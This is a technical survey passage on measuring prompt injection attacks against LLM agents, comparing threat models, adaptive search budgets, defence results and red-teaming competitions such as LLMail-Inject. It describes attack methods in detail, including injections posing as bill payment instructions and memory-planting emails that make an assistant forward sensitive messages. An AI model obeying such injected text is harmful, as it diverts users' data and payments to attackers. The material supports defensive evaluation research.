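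A defence that follows Kerckhoffs's principle can still fail if attackers can succeed without the key. DataSentinel is a fine-tuned version of known-answer detection, and its key, the string that the detecting model must repeat, can be replaced. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it by redefining the user's task without openly replacing it, which did not require knowing the string. In their tests, the user's task was to judge the sentiment of a text and the attacker's was to classify it as spam or not spam, or the reverse. The defended model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

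Attackers may also no longer need much expertise to analyse a defence whose code is public. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, researchers had AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence called DRIFT, identify hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks to exploit them. The largest rise in attack success rate was 50–60%. The MELON comparison tries to measure the value of knowledge alone, but this result also reflects the assistants' skill at writing attacks.

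### Knowledge of the user's task

An attacker who sends an email usually does not know what the recipient will ask the assistant to do with it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* treats this knowledge as independent of access to the model and measures its effect. In the single-task setting, the attacker knows the exact request and details such as file names, and TAP writes an injection for that case alone. In the task-universal setting, the attacker knows what kind of work the agent does but not what its user will ask. TAP then develops a reusable opening and ending that can be placed around the text of any attacker goal, and tests them on 18 sample pairs from three of AgentDojo's workplaces.

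The researchers ran both settings with two different models writing the attacks. The table shows the ASR in each case.

| Model under attack | Model writing the attacks | Attacker knows the exact task | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Not knowing the user's task made almost no difference to the attack success rate when GPT-5 wrote the attacks, but it eliminated most of the successes when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, probably because a text that works across many tasks is harder to find. Testers who used only a weak model to write attacks might wrongly conclude that users are fairly safe as long as nobody can predict their requests.

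On GPT-5, the universal attacks broke 30% of the pairs at least once over four separate searches, compared with about 14% for the attacks that used knowledge of the task. Those task-specific attacks worked more reliably on the pairs they did break.

An attacker who does not know the task may still know a good deal about the agent, and knowing the type of workplace may matter more than knowing the exact request. None of the 18 sample pairs came from the Travel workplace. The universal attacks worked nearly as well in Travel as elsewhere on Qwen3-4B, but they never succeeded there on GPT-5. Travel may simply be a harder setting, since a plain instruction with no optimisation almost never worked there even on Qwen3-4B.

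*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives its attacker much more information about the scenario. The attacker, AutoPI, is a program that writes injections using many different techniques and reworks those that fail. For each scenario, it receives the user's current request and the attacker's goal. After the first attempt, it also receives the document that will contain the injection, so it can match the style of the surrounding text. It has no access to the model's weights or scores, the system prompt, or information about which defences are in place.

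Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows the scenario and can try repeatedly. They call this threat model "deliberately permissive", a description they take from an Anthropic system card, and acknowledge that a real attacker rarely knows the target deployment and risks being caught with every failed attempt. They chose it because current agents resist most fixed templates. The remaining question is whether any technique still works, and such an attacker is the most likely to find one.

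Whether the attacker knew the user's request affects how to interpret both low and high success rates. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo's own template succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios and AutoPI's best strategies in 6. Rates this low are more reassuring because the attacker knew the request. Against Qwen3.6-35B, one strategy succeeded in 68.2% of scenarios. This shows that working injections exist for most of them, but not that a stranger who had to guess the request would find one.

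### Feedback after each attempt

Most automated attacks get far more feedback from a failed attempt than a stranger sending an email would. AutoPI receives the outcome of each attempt and a transcript with the agent's tool calls, their results and its visible replies. Kurakin and colleagues also give partial credit, scoring an attempt 0.4 if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted and adding up to 0.6 for correct arguments. A search can use this score to select near misses and improve them, whereas a score that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish a near miss from any other failure.

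An attacker can also get feedback from the defence. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors, they gave their search each detector's verdict and confidence score. The ASR was above 90% against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. An attacker can run an openly available detector on their own computer and read these scores, but a product that uses the same detector might reveal only that it blocked a message, or nothing at all. The tests do not separate the effect of the scores from that of the search, so they do not show how much hiding the scores would help.

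Kurakin and colleagues did isolate one kind of feedback, the target's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can show or hide this text. The researchers built 100 synthetic scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make an unrelated tool call. A group of agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash then searched for injections, once with the target's reasoning visible and once with it hidden. The table shows the attack resistance rate at 150 attempts (ARR@150), where higher is better for the defender.

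| Model under attack | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92% | 100% |

All four models resisted less often when the attacker could read their reasoning, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap is 12 scenarios out of 100, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 25 percentage points if the two samples are treated as independent. The two-point gaps are weak evidence on their own. With hidden reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash has an ARR@150 of 11% in this comparison but 17% in another that appears to use the same attacker, target and settings.

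Testers who hid Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning from attackers would have reported no successful attacks, while those who showed it would have reported eight. Which test is more relevant depends on what real attackers can see. Someone who sends a malicious email does not normally see the recipient's screen, but could try the attack on their own account and read the reasoning there if the product displays it.

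That possibility applies to every kind of feedback, because an attacker can practise on a copy. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on an email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker's email makes the assistant store an instruction that stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. The assistant then sends the user's message to the attacker, who gets no other feedback from the victim.

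The program that writes the attack email does not have that limit. It tries variants on a training version of the assistant, where another LLM scores each one from 1 to 10 and gives specific comments. The researchers then test the finished email in a separate environment. With no defence for the memory, the ASR reached 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini. Hiding information on the live system therefore gives limited protection if attackers can build a good enough copy.

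### What the attacker can write

An attacker also needs somewhere to put the text. In the email attack that Das and colleagues describe, the attacker can send a new message from a free email account and choose the sender's display name, subject and body. The attacker cannot send mail that appears to come from the user, change messages from the user's real contacts, or write directly to the assistant's memory. Earlier research on memory attacks often assumed that the attacker could write to the memory or was a user of the agent, which makes those attacks less relevant to a private email assistant.

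Other tests are less clear about who could have written the injected text. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, the agent books a tutoring session and the injection appears in the booking tool's result. A real attacker could put text there only by controlling the booking service or by filling in a field that the service repeats, such as a tutor's description of the session. This would matter a great deal for a claim about how often attackers succeed against tutoring assistants, but it matters less here because the scenario is meant to measure whether a model ignores instructions in tool results.

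It also matters whether the attacker can replace existing content, as with the AgentDojo bill described earlier, or only add to it. An attacker who sends a fake invoice controls the whole document, but one who can only comment on a genuine invoice leaves the correct payment details in place, so the agent may notice that the comment contradicts them.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that depends on this control. GPT-5 was reading a bill containing injected text that looked like the bill's own payment instructions. It noted the odd format of the account number and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. The attack worked because the injected text passed as part of the bill, which is much easier to achieve when the attacker writes the whole document.

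The channel may also restrict the text's length and form. Damianakis and Psounis found that the median length of successful injections ranged from 31 to 219 words across four attack programs. An email body has room for any of these lengths, but a calendar title or file name may not. GCG's random-looking strings can change when software stores and reloads them, so the researchers who adapted GCG to AgentDojo allowed only printable characters.

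A test can also give the attacker too little freedom. AutoPI writes only in places the benchmark provides, and it does not choose the channel or the timing. A real attacker who could choose between an email, a calendar invitation and a shared document might do better than AutoPI with the same text.

### How realistic the attacker has to be

An attacker in a test may differ from real attackers in any of these five properties, and whether the difference undermines the result depends on the claim. The test attacker must be at least as capable as real attackers to support a claim that a defence is robust, but no more capable than them to support a claim that a product is vulnerable in practice.

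Both rules follow from comparing the attacks available to the test attacker with those available to a real attacker. If the test attacker can do everything a real attacker can, the test attacker's best attack succeeds at least as often as the real attacker's best. A low success rate for that test attack therefore means a low rate for real attacks too. If the test attacker can do only what a real attacker can, any attack that succeeds in the test is also available to a real attacker.

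Suppose the email assistant's testers tell their attacker about the detector and the user's next request, and the attacker succeeds in 2 of 100 scenarios. That is good evidence that strangers, who know less, would also rarely succeed. If the attacker succeeds in 60, the company cannot claim that the assistant is robust against informed attackers, but it still does not know how often a stranger would succeed. A test that limits the attacker to what a stranger knows and can do would measure this, and even 20 successes in that test would show a practical problem.

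Often neither attacker is more capable overall. The table compares a stranger with AutoPI's attacker.

| Property | Stranger emailing the assistant | Attacker used by Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs, through their own account | Outputs only |
| Knowledge of the defence | Whatever the company publishes or testing reveals | None |
| Knowledge of the task | A guess | The exact request |
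| Feedback | Usually none unless the attack works | The outcome and transcript of each attempt |
| Write access | A whole new email | Text in places set by the benchmark |

AutoPI's attacker knows more about the task and gets more feedback, but the stranger may know more about the defence and controls the whole email. A low success rate for AutoPI would therefore not show that a defence is robust, nor would a high rate show that it is vulnerable in practice. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their figures neither estimate the risk from real attackers nor put an upper bound on what attackers outside their threat model could achieve. Testers can give the attacker the stronger version of every property when they want to claim robustness, and the weaker version when they want to claim practical vulnerability.

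The main objection to the first approach is that no real attacker knows everything, and few know the system prompt, the detector's threshold and what the user will ask next. A company that judged defences only against all-knowing attackers might reject one that would stop most of the attacks it receives. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They broke every detector they tested but still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

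One argument for assuming an all-knowing attacker is that it gives an upper bound on attack success. A company that wants to claim robustness needs that bound because it cannot know who will attack it. Another argument is that such knowledge is more realistic than it sounds. Das and colleagues give their attacker the system prompt, the memory design and the tool interface, but not the model's weights. They argue that this setup is practical as well as an upper bound, because an attacker can replicate a public deployment and probe the copy. For the email assistant, a subscription might be enough to learn how it responds to thousands of messages.

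The second reply is weaker for a private system. An outsider cannot subscribe to an assistant that a bank built for its own staff, and even a good copy of a public product does not contain the victim's mailbox. The company may also notice an account that sends it thousands of suspicious messages. These are good reasons to report a second attack success rate for a less informed attacker, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON, but weaker reasons to leave out the informed attacker, since staff can leak a design and a private product can later become public.

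A test can understate the upper bound, which is the success rate of the best attack an informed attacker could make, because the test measures only the attacks that the testers found. GCG had access to Qwen3-4B's weights but succeeded about half as often as TAP, which had no such access. Taking GCG's 23.0% as the upper bound because GCG had the most access would have understated the bound by more than 20 percentage points. Giving the attacker more information makes a low success rate convincing only if the attacker also searches hard enough to use that information.

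## How hard the attacker searches

How testers search for attacks, and for how long, can matter as much as what they let the attacker know. On Qwen3-4B, TAP beat GCG with less access to the model because it searched better. The adaptive row of the email assistant's table gives a budget of 150 queries, but a strong search and a weak one can reach very different attack success rates with the same number.

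### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes injected texts, scores each one by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method for proposing new ones. A static attack stops after the first step. In an adaptive attack on the email assistant, a program might write eight messages, run the assistant on each, keep the two that came closest to getting the contract forwarded, and use those as examples when it writes the next eight.

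*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers call two kinds of attacker "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker repeatedly tests the attack against the running system and revises it. The search that broke MELON in 76% of scenarios was only iterative-adaptive, because it used no knowledge of MELON's design. Someone who rewrites a template once to suit a known defence, and never tests it, is only defence-adaptive.

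The loop has four main forms, which differ in how the attacker generates new texts. In a gradient attack such as GCG, the attacker uses the model's gradients to shortlist token replacements. A typical run chooses 20 tokens over 500 rounds of 512 candidates each, which takes 256,000 evaluations of the model. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient-guided replacements with random ones on 50 examples and found almost no difference on average, which agrees with the AgentDojo result in the previous section.

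In a reinforcement-learning attack, an LLM writes the attack texts and training rewards it for success. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions per case. In each session, their attacker model had five tries in a row and saw the target's response and a score after each try. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make higher-scoring texts more likely. Because the improvement is in the weights, the attacker can use it on new cases.

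A search attack changes what the attacker model reads without changing its weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new texts per round after reading a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and the target's responses. A second LLM graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The program grouped the texts by length and diversity and kept the best one in each group, so an early success did not displace texts that tried different ideas.

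People can also carry out all four steps themselves. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text if the attack failed.

Automated attacks can score well without defeating the defence. During the reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ, the attacker model began repeating a string many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Without that check, a stronger search could score higher only because it found more scoring errors.

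### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Ten protect against prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The reinforcement-learning attack worked against StruQ in every case the researchers tried. For Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injections, the developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack reached 96%.

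For spotlighting and the prompt sandwich, the paper reports that attack success rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with the search. The 1% comes from adding spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, which already resisted most fixed attacks without it. The table shows two models without Meta SecAlign's training, tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with up to 800 queries each. The figures for Protect AI exclude attacker goals that its filter made impossible.

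| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwich | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

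The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in between 47% and 81% of the same scenarios. Testing with only the template would have made every defence look perfect, and also unnecessary.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent's utility when not under attack fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their small advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable rate of false positives.

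The researchers also conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be luck, since they ran the search once per scenario and say its results vary a great deal between runs.

The search also missed attacks that people found. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search broke 69% and the human participants together broke all of them, including about nine that had looked secure after the search. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had one run. Among the three participants who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

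Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test, so the benchmarks differ. DataSentinel's result, for instance, comes from text classification, and Meta SecAlign's comes from an agent with tools. The researchers also chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as the tool filter, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore provide little evidence about such defences.

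Nasr and colleagues also accept that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust.

### Why an adaptive row goes out of date

The result also depends on which model writes the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with a search that runs 16 agents at once, in eight teams of two. Each agent can test up to 20 attack texts, for a total of up to 320 queries per scenario. Each team starts with a written strategy, and its members share notes. Every agent can also look up the best texts so far. The search ends when one text works.

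The researchers ran it on their 100 synthetic scenarios, with the filters outside the models switched off. The table shows the attack resistance rate for four Gemini models and one open-weight model, Kimi K3. The last column is for the full 320 queries, and the others are for 150.

| Model under attack | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks | 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
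|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Measured resistance depended on the attacker and its query budget, even though the models under attack stayed the same. None of the three Flash models found a successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon in 150 queries. When Argon was also the attacker, the target Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios, falling to 66% at the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and 34% against the strongest.

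An adaptive row in a matrix therefore goes out of date as attacker models improve. A high ASR remains valid while the defence stays the same, because the attacks that worked still exist. A low ASR may no longer hold once the next model is released, so it should come with the attacker model's name and the test date. If the email assistant's testers used an older model for their adaptive search, their 45 successes against the fine-tuned model are a minimum.

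It is hard to predict how much resistance will fall against a stronger attacker. Averaged over all seven target models, resistance was 42.1% against both of the older attackers, 38.7% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23.1% against Argon. The first three results gave no basis for predicting the drop to 23.1%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill at other kinds of hacking may indicate how good an attacker a model will be. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Argon scored 87.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 22.3%. But GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 54.4% and was little better than Gemini 3.8 Flash at attacking Argon, which resisted GLM-5.3 in 96.9% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 99.1%. The link is tentative because there are only five attackers to compare.

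Attackers can also improve by saving strategies from successful searches in a database that later searches use. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty database. At 150 queries, the model resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when the database was kept empty, and in 5% when it was allowed to grow from one scenario to the next. Starting with a database built up against an older Gemini model made almost no difference to Argon, but it helped the weaker attacker.

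When the database grows, later scenarios benefit from queries spent on earlier ones, so a budget of 150 queries per scenario no longer counts all the queries that contribute to each result. The results also depend on the order of the scenarios, so a tester can't treat them as independent when calculating a confidence interval. The 5% may still be the more relevant figure for a company whose product faces the same attackers for months, since those attackers can use what they learn from one victim against the next.

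Most companies would struggle to run a search this strong. Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers rarely release their attack programs, for fear of misuse. The only open-source adaptive attack they could reproduce, from the Prompt Siren toolkit, succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the product's defences switched on. A version of their own search, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker, succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. Both numbers are small, but a company relying on the public tool would have missed some attacks that a modest search could find.

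### One cell or a curve

A single attack success rate (ASR) describes the result at one attack budget. Pandya and colleagues argue that testers should show how the ASR changes as the budget grows. They attacked two models defended by SecAlign and measured the budget as the number of tokens the attacker could add around an instruction. They had full access to the models' weights and tried to make each model begin its reply with one fixed word.

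They compared GCG with their own attack, ASTRA. ASTRA first looks for tokens that concentrate the model's attention on the attacker's instruction, where attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token counts when the model produces the next one. It then uses the result as the starting point for GCG. Each rate in the table comes from 40 examples, so one example changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

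| Tokens added | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 20 tokens, the budget SecAlign's developers used, the defence seems to work far better on Llama than on Mistral. ASTRA's ASR is 20% on Llama and 75% on Mistral. A reader who saw only these results would have good reason to choose the Llama version, but with 35 tokens, perhaps ten words more, the gap shrinks from 55 points to 10.

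The position of the added tokens may have mattered more than their number. With the 20-token budget, all the added tokens came after the attacker's instruction. The larger budgets also allowed tokens before it, and the biggest increase on Llama, from 20% to 57.5%, came with that change.

Pandya and colleagues propose that a strong defence should show only a small rise in ASR when the attacker's budget grows a lot. This standard is more demanding than a low rate at one budget, and harder to meet by choosing a convenient stopping point. When the budget is the number of queries, testers can plot ASR against it with little extra work, because if they stop each search at its first success, they already know how many queries it took. The email assistant's testers could report their results at 1, 10, 50 and 150 queries without rerunning the attack.

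An attack's success rate can level off as it makes more queries even when the remaining scenarios are still vulnerable. The search used by Nasr and colleagues mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people broke all 29 scenarios on which both were tested. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several searches in parallel would make better use of a large budget than one long search.

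The swarm in the DeepMind study was still making progress when it stopped. Between 150 and 320 queries, the number of scenarios in which it broke Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13 to 34 out of 100. If each query had been an independent attempt with a fixed chance of success, resistance should have stayed at or above about 74%, but Kurakin and colleagues measured 66%. The agents probably learned from their failures, although with so few scenarios part of the difference could be chance.

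Budgets are also hard to compare because papers measure them in different units. Pandya and colleagues count added tokens, Kurakin and colleagues count queries, and Damianakis and Psounis compare attack programs that have used the same amount of computing. ASTRA took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of evaluations, so a comparison that is fair in evaluations can be unfair in time.

Some papers replace the curve with the median number of queries before the first success. Nasr and colleagues give a median of 73.5 queries for GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting. This median excludes the 53% of scenarios that the search never broke, so it shows how quickly the search broke the others but not how many it broke.

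### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Developers often train a model on the attacks their testers find, so a tester who finds more successful attacks should produce a stronger defence. *PIPETTE* tested this with PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published programs that use reinforcement learning to write injections. Each attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Help Net Security's article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives the counts behind the study's percentages.

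| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| ASR during practice | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| ASR after retraining, worst of three new attacks | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The attack program with twice the other's success rate produced the weaker defence. He et al. attribute this partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker model finds one technique that works and keeps reusing it. A model trained on thousands of versions of one technique may learn to resist that technique and little else. Both programs include a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

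The evidence for this result is limited. With 40 test cases, the 95% interval for the 20-point gap runs from about −1 to 41 points if the two samples are treated as independent. The researchers also picked those 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. Help Net Security reports that the same pattern appeared in three of four setups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It also reports that the researchers do not claim narrow coverage is the only cause.

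An earlier paper from the same group, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect. When the researchers added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of fixed templates, the ASR fell on attacks like those in the training set but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on a family of attacks the model had not seen. The added attacks had clustered around two templates.

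PIPETTE is the group's attempt to fix this. An LLM describes the strategy behind each successful attack, and the program builds a dictionary of basic strategies that combine to explain these descriptions. The attacker model earns an extra reward when a new attack works and the dictionary cannot explain it well. A reworded copy of an old attack earns less because the dictionary already covers its strategy.

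Agents trained this way had ASRs between 0% and 10% against attackers that could revise their texts over about 250 attempts. PIPETTE's developers produced this result themselves, using a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks. Given the DeepMind results, a low ASR against such a small attacker is weak evidence that the agents would resist a larger one. The developers have also not checked the LLM's scores for new strategies against human judgement.

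OpenAI ran into mode collapse with GPT-Red, an attacker model it described in July 2026. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Kurakin and colleagues say GPT-Red advances on earlier methods by using self-play, in which the attacker model helps make the defending model more robust. In principle, self-play should also encourage variety, because a technique stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it. But OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by inspection, so outsiders cannot compare it with that of other attackers.

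The problem also affects matrices, because an ASR counts broken scenarios and not the different ways of breaking them. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, an attack program whose developers tried two ways of searching. Refining attacks that had already worked gave an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while continually trying new ones gave a lower ASR of 40.0% but found 81. In the same tests, PIGuard lowered the ASR more than MELON or spotlighting did, but none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

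A defence that blocks the most common technique can greatly reduce the attack success rate even if every other technique still works, and an attacker needs only one. Even a large general search may fail to explore a given technique thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis report a Google test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which the attacker could adapt over 150 attempts. The model held out in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, and in 36% when Google limited it to imitating the structure of the conversation. The narrower search did better because it used all its attempts on a weak point that the general search had barely explored.

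Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting technique coverage next to the ASR. They measure it as the share of a published list of 34 techniques that produced at least one successful injection. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, their program AutoPI covered more than 90% of the list, while none of the attackers they compared it with exceeded 65%. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it works through the same list when it writes its attacks. Coverage also doesn't measure techniques missing from the list, but it would at least show whether thousands of successful attacks were mostly copies of one another.

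### Whether the attacker's computing should be unlimited

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence gives no real security if a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run LLMs, can overcome it in 24 hours. Anyone can rent such chips. The need for computing power does protect encrypted data, but only because no attacker could obtain enough to break the encryption.

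ASTRA broke more than half the examples on both models with 25 injected tokens, after at most 256,000 evaluations per example. There are about 10^125 ways to fill 25 positions from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, far more than the number of possible keys in modern encryption. But many different texts can divert a model, and the attacker can use the score to see which ones are getting closer. An encryption key has only one correct value, and a nearly correct guess gives no hint that it is close.

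Each attempt also takes little computing. Damianakis and Psounis report that one attempt, including any training beforehand, takes 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI and between 2.9 and 14.5 with three other programs. At those rates, one GPU could make roughly 6,000 to 144,000 attempts a day. The search that broke most of the 12 defences was limited to 800 attempts per scenario.

But a real attacker also has to avoid detection, as Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge. Suppose the email assistant's company notices 1% of failed attacks and blocks their senders. An attacker who needs 13 attempts has an 88% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance falls to 22% for 150 attempts and 4% for 320. The attacker may also have to pay for access to the product and open a new account after each block. A test with unlimited attempts doesn't account for these obstacles.

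This reply is convincing for attempts on the company's live system but not for practice on a copy. If the copy is an open-weight model, the company would see none of the failures. Testers can allow for this by setting a large budget of attempts on a copy and a small one for the live system. If the company wants the results to reflect its blocking of suspicious senders, the test can include the blocking and end a scenario when the block takes effect.

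For many of the systems in these studies, the number of queries the attacker is allowed hardly affects the conclusion. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, half of the successful searches needed 14 queries or fewer, few enough for an attacker to attempt even at some risk of detection. The limit matters more for Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at 320. Before accepting either figure, a company would have to decide whether anyone could make that many attempts.

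## Attacks reused from other systems and attacks written by people

For many published attack success rates, testers inserted previously collected attack texts into their scenarios and counted how many worked, without searching for new attacks. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), most tests of defences use a fixed list of known injections. The email assistant's testers did the same for the first two rows of their table, the fixed templates and the transferred attacks.

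Replaying old attacks measures resistance to known attacks, which is useful because some attackers only copy what has worked elsewhere. A high rate shows that copying is enough. A low rate is weaker evidence, since the test leaves out attackers who write something new for the system they are attacking. He et al. compared the two kinds of attacker on Qwen3-4B with a range of defences. Averaged across the defences, the highest ASR was 21.7% with AgentDojo's built-in attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. A low rate may not even hold for a different list of old attacks. *PIArena* (2026) tested defences on several benchmarks and found that defences that worked on one often failed on others.

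The result of a replay therefore depends on where the attacks came from. Two large competitions, in which people wrote the attacks, show how.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge to attack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote the subject and body of one email. A simulated user then made a fixed request, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an unrequested email with the required content to the required address. The challenge had four levels, which differed in the mailbox and in how emails reached the assistant.

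| Level | User's request | Attacker's email | Content to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the 2 latest emails | Always included, in last place | A fixed word |
| 2 | Summarise the 10 latest emails | Always included, in the middle | A fixed word |
| 3 | A question about a named project | Included only if a search ranks it in the top 10 | A fixed word |
| 4 | A question about a budget | Included only if a search ranks it in the top 10 | A profit forecast from another email |

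The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, a small open-weight model, or GPT-4o-mini, with one of five defences. The first was spotlighting, and the second was Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier that looks for injections in the text. The third, TaskTracker, uses the model's internal activations to detect whether reading the emails has changed the model's task. The fourth was an LLM judge that read the emails and decided whether they contained an injection. The fifth combined the other four.

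In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked reworded copies of earlier successful attacks, and ran a second phase that added 110 teams and 90,916 submissions. In total, 839 people took part and produced 208,095 different texts.

Making the assistant send an email was much easier than doing so undetected. The table covers the main-phase submissions that reached the assistant.

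| Outcome | Not flagged by a detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address and content both correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The assistant produced exactly the email the attacker wanted about 24,400 times, but a detector flagged 88% of those submissions. The attack success rate would have been 6.7% if detection were ignored, but it was 0.8% when attacks also had to evade the detector.

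The assistant called the tool for 19% of flagged submissions and 4% of the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal. The trade-off may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the unflagged group includes harmless emails that participants sent to see how the defences reacted. It also includes every submission against spotlighting alone, which has no detector.

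The researchers compared defences by the share of teams that eventually succeeded, because the share of successful submissions depended on where teams spent their time. The first column of figures below is for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, and the second is an average over all four levels. The last column comes from running the detectors on 1,000 real business emails from Enron.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before first success | False positives |
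|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% to 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 10.0% |

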